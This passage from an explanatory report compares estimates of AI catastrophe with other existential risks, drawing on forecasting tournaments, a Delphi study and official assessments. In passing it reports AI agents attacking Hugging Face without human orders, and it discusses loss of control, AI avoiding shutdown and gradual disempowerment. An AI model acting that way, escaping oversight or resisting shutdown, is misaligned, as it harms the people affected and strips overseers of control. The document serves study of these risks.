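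Suppose that building such an AI now carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and that ten more years of safety research would reduce this to 5%. Suppose also that all other existential risks add up to 0.1% a year and that safe AI would end them. The chances of avoiding a catastrophe are:

Build now: 1 − 0.10 = 90%

Wait ten years: 0.999¹⁰ × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 94%

Waiting is the better option in this case. But if the background risk is 1% a year, the second line becomes 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95, or about 86%, and building now is better. The two options are equal when the background risk is about 0.54% a year.

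Most estimates of existential risk in earlier sections are well below that. Ord's 1 in 30 per century for engineered pandemics is about 0.03% a year, and tripling it to allow for other dangers gives only 0.1%. At 0.03% a year, a ten-year wait would be worthwhile even if it only reduced the risk from AI from 10% to 9.6%.

Someone who counts every global catastrophe, including a nuclear war that most people survive, might use a background risk of 1% or more. They would then have to count lesser AI catastrophes too, so the 10% and 5% would also need to rise.

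The example also assumes that waiting makes AI safer. If cautious developers stop while careless ones continue, or if nobody uses the time well, delay only prolongs exposure to the background risk. That risk may not stay constant either, because attackers could keep using existing AI models while work on more advanced ones is paused. On the other hand, if safe AI would remove only half of the background risk, waiting adds about half as much risk.

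A permanent ban differs from a ten-year delay because the background risk would accumulate indefinitely. If that risk stayed at 0.1% a year and only AI could reduce it, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall below 90% after about 105 years. Over a longer period, building AI now would be safer than never building it.

### Protective technologies first

Besides building everything now or waiting, people could speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Bostrom proposed this approach, called differential technological development, in his 2002 paper. In the example above, it would lower the background risk during the wait.

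Yudkowsky gave a practical reason to concentrate on speeding up useful technologies. A small group can do that by itself, but slowing down a dangerous technology takes the cooperation of most of the people who could build it, and stopping it completely takes nearly all of them.

*Converging Risks* applies the idea to AI. It recommends getting DNA screening and other biological defences into use before widely available AI makes misuse much easier. It also describes a system in which developers release low-risk defensive tools widely, control access to riskier ones and limit the most dangerous to trusted defenders. If a capability will spread anyway, defenders could at least have it first. However, some beneficial uses would arrive later, and somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender.

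It isn't always obvious which technologies are protective. A program that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Missile defence is even harder to classify. Golden Dome, a large new system the United States announced in January 2025, might protect Americans, but a rival could fear that it would stop the few missiles the rival had left after an American first strike. That rival might then build more missiles or prepare to launch them sooner. Vaccines and repaired software don't threaten anyone in this way, so differential development is easier to apply to pandemics and cyber attacks than to nuclear weapons.

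### A multiplier or a new hazard?

After 18 months of work on AI and global risk, the Federation of American Scientists concluded in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks and the ways they interact, and that it "doesn’t simply introduce a new category of risk".

*Converging Risks* explains this with a formula from national security:

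Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

This resembles the earlier disaster formula, with threat (the people who might cause harm and what they can do) in place of hazard, and consequence (the resulting damage) in place of exposure. AI can raise all three parts at once. If it raised each by 20%, total risk would rise by about 73%. The Federation warns against taking the formula literally because the parts affect one another. For example, attackers change their plans when defences improve.

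If AI were only a multiplier, it would be harmless in a world with nothing to multiply. Getting rid of nuclear weapons, for example, would also get rid of AI's contribution to nuclear war. People who think AI is a new hazard as well would add a second term:

Total risk = (AI's effect × existing risks) + risk from AI itself

The second term covers the sudden loss of control and gradual disempowerment described in the previous section, both of which could happen without a war or a pandemic. The two terms can overlap, since an AI system might use a pathogen or a cyber attack to take power, so adding them could count the same disaster twice.

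The Federation's *Converging Risks* considers both the view that AI is a normal technology, with people and institutions remaining the actors, and the view that AI systems could become actors themselves. Its worst cases include both sudden and gradual loss of control, though it notes that current systems don't seem to have all the abilities these would require.

The evidence for the first term is more direct, because AI is already finding software flaws and entering military systems. The evidence for the second is mostly arguments and early warning signs, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which no person ordered.

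Whether a risk predates AI or comes from AI itself affects which measures reduce it. Vaccines and crisis hotlines between governments reduce the older risks whether or not AI is involved, but they would do little about gradual disempowerment. Monitoring AI systems and keeping a reliable way to shut them down are aimed mainly at the risks AI itself creates. Secure software helps with both, because an AI system that escaped human control could exploit the same flaws as a human attacker.

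## How likely is an AI catastrophe compared with the others?

All published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are judgements, since there are no past cases to count. They range from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 20%, largely because they cover different events and different periods.

Five sets of estimates cover most of this comparison. In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his own odds of existential catastrophe from each major risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Rose Hadshar has summarised the tournament's AI forecasts. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* summarises the nuclear forecasts, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarises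 those on disease.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2024, seven members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record in public competitions, published odds for more than a dozen kinds of disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025.

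| Who and when | What counts | Period | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 0.01% |
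| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | 0.85% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Next 100 years | 5% | – | – | – |
| Samotsvety, 2024 | Over 1 million deaths in one year | Next ten years | 10% | 23% (any war) | 2.2% (biological weapons) | 22% |
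| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2025–2030 | 21.5% (the highest of 24 AI risks) | – | – | – |

The tournament figures are medians. The experts' figure in each column is the median among specialists in that risk, so different columns reflect different people's forecasts.

### Where the estimates agree

The AI column is hard to interpret by itself, because the definition of the event keeps changing. Comparisons within a row are more informative.

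Every group that compared the risks of extinction or existential catastrophe ranked AI first. Ord thought AI three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe, and a hundred times as likely as nuclear war. The superforecasters gave far lower numbers, but their 0.38% chance of extinction from AI was still about five times their figure for nuclear weapons and about 90 times their 0.0043% for non-human causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. It was also more than three times the ceiling of 1 in 870 per century that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated for all natural extinction risks together.

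Forecasters don't always rank AI as the most likely cause of smaller disasters. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, though the experts put AI ahead. Samotsvety rated war and natural pandemics more than twice as likely as AI to kill a million people in a year. The group counted four such pandemics in the past century, which implies about a 34% chance per decade, and then lowered its estimate to 22%, partly because medicine has improved.

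AI ranks higher as the disasters get worse. Dividing a group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how often its members expected a catastrophe to end in extinction, though only a rough one because the figures are medians from different questions. For the superforecasters, this is about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and 1% for engineered pathogens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI may stand out because it could deliberately hunt down survivors, which a virus or a bomb can't do. Someone who worries mainly about disasters that kill millions in the next decade would have good reason to put war and ordinary pandemics first.

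These groups did not reach their views independently. The tournament's organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Hadshar also lists a much lower estimate from Fodor, a critic of Ord, who puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%. The groups' agreement is good evidence that people who study these risks closely tend to rank AI near the top, but weaker evidence that they are right.

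### Ord's odds and what he has changed

Ord put the total existential risk at 1 in 6, with AI the largest part. He put climate change at 1 in 1,000, the same as nuclear war. He warned that he was aiming for "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). So his 10% for AI is not very far from the tournament experts' 3%, but it is much harder to reconcile with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

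In a 2024 talk called *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described how four of the risks had changed since he wrote the book. He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because much of it had come from the possibility of extreme warming, which now looked less likely. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered, and the top of the likely range for warming from doubled carbon dioxide had dropped from 4.5 to 4 °C, after barely changing in 40 years.

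Nuclear risk had risen because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war and a new arms race looked likely. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk, had also left the field.

For pandemics, the changes were mixed. Governments handled covid-19 worse than Ord had expected and then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, but scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was about ten years.

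Developments in AI were also mixed. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents trained to beat opponents, with no information about human values. The language models that later became the leading systems were trained on a vast amount of human writing and were not agents by default, so the scenario in his book no longer applied directly. But the largest companies in the world had begun to race each other. Developers have since turned language models into agents that work by themselves for hours, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so the point about agents is less reassuring now.

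### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They first made their own forecasts. They then worked in teams, where they tried to persuade one another, wrote up the best arguments for high and low estimates, and revised their numbers.

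The organisers paid prizes for good arguments as well as accuracy. Accuracy is hard to reward when the answer won't be known until 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted the other participants' answers, and the closest predictions scored best.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period within that period. It counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would meet the definition of a catastrophe, since even the Black Death took longer than five years. A permanent dictatorship, or a world in which people lived comfortably but had lost control to AI, would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction. Ord's definition includes both scenarios, which explains part of the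 difference between his figures and the tournament's.

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It matters which group people quote. Saeri and colleagues, for example, write that the tournament's forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 3%, without mentioning the superforecasters' much lower figure.

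### Why debate did not close the gap

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion moved neither group much, even though each had information the other lacked and the organisers offered money for persuasion. The paper suggests that people look harder for evidence that supports their existing view when nobody will prove them wrong for decades. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

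Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise, and found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as more hype. Others remembered waiting a week or more for a reply, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning.

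A follow-up project suggests that the format was not the main problem. The institute recruited 22 people with strong views, half of them sceptics and half concerned about AI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned group.

Each participant spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that by the end they understood each other's arguments, but their views had barely converged.

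The project also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between the two sides. The best single question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Answering it would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 1%. The Hugging Face attack met only some of these conditions, because people could still switch the agents off.

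The sceptics thought AI would probably become very capable and could eventually be catastrophic. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant intellectual work, while the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, or a similarly severe collapse in population and well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI will become dangerous, and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% for this century does not imply that the long-term risk is low.

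### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

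| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results are not independent, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them, so their combined support for the experts' view of AI is probably closer to that of a single result. If they were independent, the combined strength of the evidence would be the product of the four ratios, about 65, which would strongly support the experts' view.

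Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of climate technology, the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Specialists may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

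Individuals in both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer group medians to any one person's estimate.

### Do the errors discredit the low estimates?

The superforecasters' errors are a reason to raise their estimates of AI risk, but by a limited amount. Their own answers to a later survey suggest how much. The institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures are lower than the main results because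 fewer people answered.)

If AI could cause extinction only after AGI, these answers would imply that the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 about a 22% chance:

0.225% ÷ 1% ≈ 22%

The same calculation for the experts gives about 33%. If recent progress convinced everyone that AGI by 2070 was certain, the superforecasters' estimate would move to 1% and the experts' to 6%. The experts' estimate would still be six times as high, down from about nine, so most of the disagreement would remain. That disagreement is about what happens once such systems exist, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

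An early arrival could raise the estimates, since it would leave more years before 2100 for something to go wrong. The superforecasters' figure rose to 3% with a deadline of 2200. But when the institute asked some forecasters again in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, most did not want to change their answers.

The institute also checked whether the participants with the best short-range records held particular views about long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so this check gives us no good reason to place more trust in either the most worried or the least worried participants.

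The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risks, so reciprocal scoring seems to favour the low estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth by this measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may know one another's views well.

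More short-range results will arrive in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom has declared that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The long-range forecasts may never be scored in a useful way. If humanity survives to 2100, that will hardly favour a 0.38% forecast of extinction over a 3% one, because the first gave survival a 99.62% chance and the second 97%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name slow feedback as a basic difficulty for forecasting tournaments on existential risk.

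### The Delphi study

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then change their answers. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to famous colleagues, and repeated rounds help remove disagreements that come from misreading the question. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds and asked about 24 AI risks, from privacy violations to weapons.

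For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and for one in which they take practical, cost-effective steps.

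Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Cyberattacks and weapons came next at 21.0%, followed by concentration of power at 18.0%. Practical steps brought most of the risks below 10%, but none to 5% or less. The three highest risks stayed above 10%, as did environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment.

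These figures can't be compared with the odds of extinction, because the Delphi study counts much smaller harms. Its financial threshold is $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina would have passed with roughly $170 billion of damage. Bostrom and Cirkovic's marker for a global catastrophe is $10 trillion, a hundred times higher. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's requires one million. An expert who thought human extinction impossible could therefore give a 20% chance of catastrophic harm from AI by 2030 without contradiction.

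Even within the study, "catastrophic" covers very different outcomes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also describe the results as a summary of expert beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and note that a small change in the thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, argues that most risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable and require someone to reduce it. The argument doesn't depend on extinction, so the low threshold for what counts as a catastrophe doesn't undermine it. But the experts' forecasts must be roughly right for the argument to hold, and nobody has yet checked them against events.

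### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who think a danger is trivial rarely spend their careers on it, so experts on a risk are likely to rate it higher than other well-informed people would. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

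Some of the groups were also very small. The tournament had 14 experts on biological risk, eight of them graduate students. Only seven of the 14 answered the final survey that produced the 1% figure for extinction from engineered pathogens. Williams warns against treating these experts as representative of their field. Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers was much larger, but only about 15% of those invited took part.

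The wording of a question can affect the answer as much as the choice of people asked. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, though nobody seems to have tested them in the same way. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the AI researchers' median rose from 5% to 10% when the question specified that the cause was a human inability to control advanced AI, although this narrower event should be less likely.

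The method of combining answers also affects the result. Six Samotsvety forecasters gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Their ordinary average is about 17% and their median is 13%. The group averaged the odds using a method that gives less weight to high outliers, and got 9.7%. The tournament reports medians and the Delphi study reports ordinary averages, so the Delphi figures would tend to be higher even if both had asked the same question.

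It is also unclear what most of the estimates assume governments and companies will do in the meantime. Tournament participants had to forecast what would happen all things considered, including any new laws. Two people who disagree completely about whether new laws are needed could therefore both say 1%, one because AI seems harmless and the other because it seems so dangerous that governments will be forced to control it.

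### Double counting

Samotsvety's rules can count one event under several risks. In its example, an army fighting a world war uses a pathogen designed by AI and kills more than a million people. This counts as an AI disaster, a biological weapons disaster and a world war. That is a reasonable way to estimate each risk, but adding the rows together would count some events more than once.

Adding them would give a total of about 98%. Even leaving out the separate row for world war and treating everything else as independent, the chance of at least one such disaster in ten years would be about 61%, and the overlaps should make the true figure lower still. The Delphi study has the same problem. If its 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

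1 − (0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 89%

Saeri and colleagues make no such claim. They note that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

Double counting can also distort the ranking. One Samotsvety forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. If it arrived, the forecaster put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70%, and if it didn't, at 20%:

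(0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 40%

Both conditional figures include wars fought with AI. A forecaster who counted those only as wars would have given AI a lower number while expecting the same events. As armies and laboratories use AI for more of their work, more disasters will count as AI catastrophes under a broad definition, including some that would have happened anyway. To measure how much danger AI adds, forecasters would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from any cause in a world with advanced AI and in a world without it.

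## Where do official and scientific assessments place AI?

Governments, foundations and scientific bodies regularly publish lists of the worst dangers facing the world, and most now include AI. The entry can mean anything from faulty military software to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, so we learn little from it until we know which dangers the compilers had in mind.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

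The 2024 RAND assessment examines the six hazards that Congress named in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND did not select them from a wider list. The Act covers the next 30 years and uses "existential risk" to mean only human extinction, so a permanent dictatorship would not qualify as one.

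Willis and colleagues reviewed the existing evidence on each hazard and chose not to focus on probabilities. They describe AI as amplifying the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and also as a danger in its own right that could destabilise economies, governments and infrastructure or even disempower humanity. In their chart of the evidence, they plot "unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from AI's effects on existing risks.

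AI also stands out in the RAND researchers' list of remedies. For each of the other five hazards, they name ways to respond and recover, such as stockpiling food or developing medicines faster. For AI, they list ways to prevent or interrupt a disaster, including pausing development until safety protocols exist and being able to roll a system back. They call response and recovery "not applicable" because nobody knows what there would be to recover from. That now looks a little too pessimistic, since a year later other RAND researchers ran an exercise on a robot insurgency and produced a list of preparations.

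Willis and colleagues recommend that governments write plans for a risk once adequate evidence supports its assessment. By their ratings, AI does not meet that test, so research would come first. They add that planners must adapt to uncertainties that research will not resolve, and the uncertainties about AI may be among them.

### The Global Challenges Foundation

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers five risks, without scoring or ranking them: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and AI in military decision-making. Each risk has a short overview and an essay by a specialist. Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, wrote the essay on military AI.

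Garcia is concerned with decision support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. These systems can fail in circumstances unlike their training data, or an enemy can feed them false data. Armed forces may also adopt them before testing them properly, for fear of falling behind. Garcia considers the use of these systems in nuclear command the most serious case.

The AI chapter covers a narrow part of the subject. It does not deal with terrorists who use AI, or with AI systems that escape civilian control. It comes closest to the wider debate when it warns that automation may shift authority from people to machines in ways nobody deliberately chose, a military form of gradual disempowerment. Natural pandemics have no chapter at all, although they plainly meet the Global Challenges Foundation's own definition of a global catastrophic risk, which requires a danger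 to much of humanity on several continents. A risk's absence may therefore mean only that the editors picked five topics for the year.

### The Lancet Commission

The most ambitious recent comparison comes from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*. Its assessment of 17 threats to health up to 2100, published on 11 October 2026, placed AI in the top category. One of the Commission's two chairs is Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. When the journal announced the Commission, IHME (2022) named pandemics, climate change, conflict, changing age structures, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance as threats the Commission would examine, but did not mention AI.

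The Commission measures everything in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Covid-19 cost about 500 million of them. The score for each threat is the number of DALYs that policy could save, which the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes as the gap between a plausible worst future and a plausible best one:

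Avoidable DALYs = DALYs in the worst plausible future − DALYs in the best plausible future

A threat that would cause 30 billion DALYs in the worst future and 10 billion in the best would score 20 billion, while one that would cause 30 billion whatever anybody did would score zero. The ranking therefore shows where policy could prevent the most harm, which isn't necessarily where the danger is greatest.

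The Commission arranged the results as a pyramid. The top tier contains two threats with "extinction potential" before 2100, malicious AI and nuclear conflict, though the Commission considers both unlikely. The middle tier contains 15 threats that could each cause more than a billion avoidable DALYs, and the bottom tier contains all smaller threats. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the 15 as air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, alcohol, high blood pressure, income inequality, low educational attainment, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing.

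Obesity, including poor diet and low physical activity, has the largest avoidable burden of the 15, at 23.1 billion DALYs, or about as much as 46 covid-19 pandemics. Low educational attainment and income inequality come next. The scores can't be added together, because the Commission calculated each one separately and the same person may lose the same healthy years to obesity, high blood pressure and poverty.

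The score for malicious AI depends heavily on the probability assigned to the worst case, because the expected burden is an average over many futures in which little happens and a few in which nearly everyone dies. The score for obesity is less sensitive to such an estimate, since obesity is already shortening hundreds of millions of lives and its burden will be large in any plausible future.

With no past cases to count, the Commission turned to forecasts. According to Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, it used the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters gave AI-driven extinction by 2100 a 0.4% chance and AI specialists gave it 3%. A rough calculation shows how much the choice between them matters. If eight billion people would each have had about 40 more healthy years, their extinction would cost 320 billion DALYs:

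At 0.4%: 0.004 × 320 billion ≈ 1.3 billion DALYs

At 3%: 0.03 × 320 billion ≈ 9.6 billion DALYs

At the lower odds, AI would barely exceed the Commission's one-billion threshold. At the higher odds, its toll would be about two-fifths that of obesity. This calculation doesn't use the Commission's own model, and it leaves out everyone not yet born. A Chinese-language column on 凤凰网, *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), gives the Commission's scores as about 10.4 billion for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. If those scores are right, the Commission's figure is much closer to what the specialists' odds would produce. But a user uploaded the column, and I wouldn't rely on it.

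The forecasts were also four years old when the Commission published, and both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Other people's estimates would give very different scores. Anderson mentions Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. That is one person's opinion, and he works on the problem professionally, but the same rough calculation using his estimate would rank AI above obesity. The Commission wants a permanent monitor to keep updating its estimates, and the estimate for AI needs updating most.

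### Malicious use without loss of control

The Commission lists the malicious use of AI as a threat. *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) describes this threat only as AI-enabled biological weapons. Dockrill quotes slightly broader wording from the Commission, "malicious AI, including using AI to create new bioweapons". Neither description covers a system that escapes its developers without anyone intending harm.

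This doesn't match the odds, because the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI in general, including loss of control. If the Commission applied the whole 0.4% or 3% to malicious use, it overstated that threat, perhaps by a lot, since many of the people most worried about extinction from AI worry mainly about misalignment. If it applied only part, somebody had to decide how much, because the tournament's headline figures don't separate malicious use from other causes.

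A health ministry that worked from this list would fund DNA screening and vaccines, and set rules on who may use the most capable biological models. These measures would be useful, but the ministry would have no reason to fund monitoring of AI agents inside companies, or research into whether a system has the goals its developers intended. Solving the problem of control can even make misuse easier, because a terrorist would want a perfectly obedient system.

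There is somewhat better evidence for malicious use. The 凤凰网 column reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used Claude in ways that might have supported biological weapons work. In one, a user wanted help with a grant application to study which mutations make the chikungunya virus spread more efficiently. Some of these users may have been ordinary scientists, and the cases are a long way from a pandemic. The attack on Hugging Face is just as far from a takeover, but it is similar evidence because it is also an observed early step. The evidence alone therefore does not seem to justify including one risk and leaving out the other.

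The unit of measurement is a better explanation. DALYs can measure deaths from an engineered virus or extinction by any cause, but not a loss of freedom or influence. If people lived long and healthy lives in a world controlled by AI systems or a permanent dictator, the DALY count would be zero, although many researchers would call that world an existential catastrophe. An assessment of threats to health can reasonably leave this out, provided readers don't mistake it for an assessment of all threats.

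### The Doomsday Clock, the Davos survey and a national register

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, expresses its view of the danger as the time on a clock. In January 2026 its Science and Security Board moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board considers nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies together and sets the time by discussion, so nobody can say how many of the four seconds were due to AI. In its 2026 statement, the board describes AI mostly as something that makes other dangers worse, through military use, disinformation and help with designing pathogens. The clock time does not correspond to a probability, so it can't be compared with a forecast.

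The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks AI against other risks, using a survey of more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society. They rated the severity of 33 risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the biggest rise of any risk on the list. But the category covers any negative consequence of AI, intended or not, for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so the ratings don't distinguish worry about redundancies from worry about extinction. Misinformation and cyber insecurity are listed as separate risks, so some of the harm that AI does will be counted there.

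Emergency planners use national risk registers to decide what to prepare for. The United Kingdom publishes one of the most detailed. Its 2023 edition covers 89 acute risks, such as a pandemic or the failure of the electricity grid, and for each one officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario and score its likelihood and impact. The register mentions AI as a chronic risk rather than an acute one. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually wear down the economy or society, and the register's examples for AI are disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks, including AI, into a separate analysis.

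The distinction between sudden emergencies and slow-developing risks is useful to emergency planners, who need boats ready for a flood but not for a slow decline in trust. Classing AI as a slow-developing risk suits gradual disempowerment quite well, but it suits a sudden loss of control badly, since that would be an emergency if it happened.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

Laws on AI also use the term "catastrophic", but with far lower thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

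| Source | Term | People harmed | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| UK register | Catastrophic impact | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | Global catastrophe (upper marker) | 10 million killed | $10 trillion |
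| The 2022 tournament | Catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity killed within five years | None |

California's threshold for deaths is 200,000 times lower than Bostrom and Cirkovic's marker, and its threshold for damage is 10,000 times lower. A bad train crash could reach California's threshold of 50 deaths. The law sets low thresholds because a legislature wants companies to act well before a disaster becomes global, and a duty that began at ten million deaths would be useless to a regulator. A company's report on "catastrophic risk" in California may therefore have nothing to do with global catastrophe, and quoting the two kinds of estimate side by side would be misleading.

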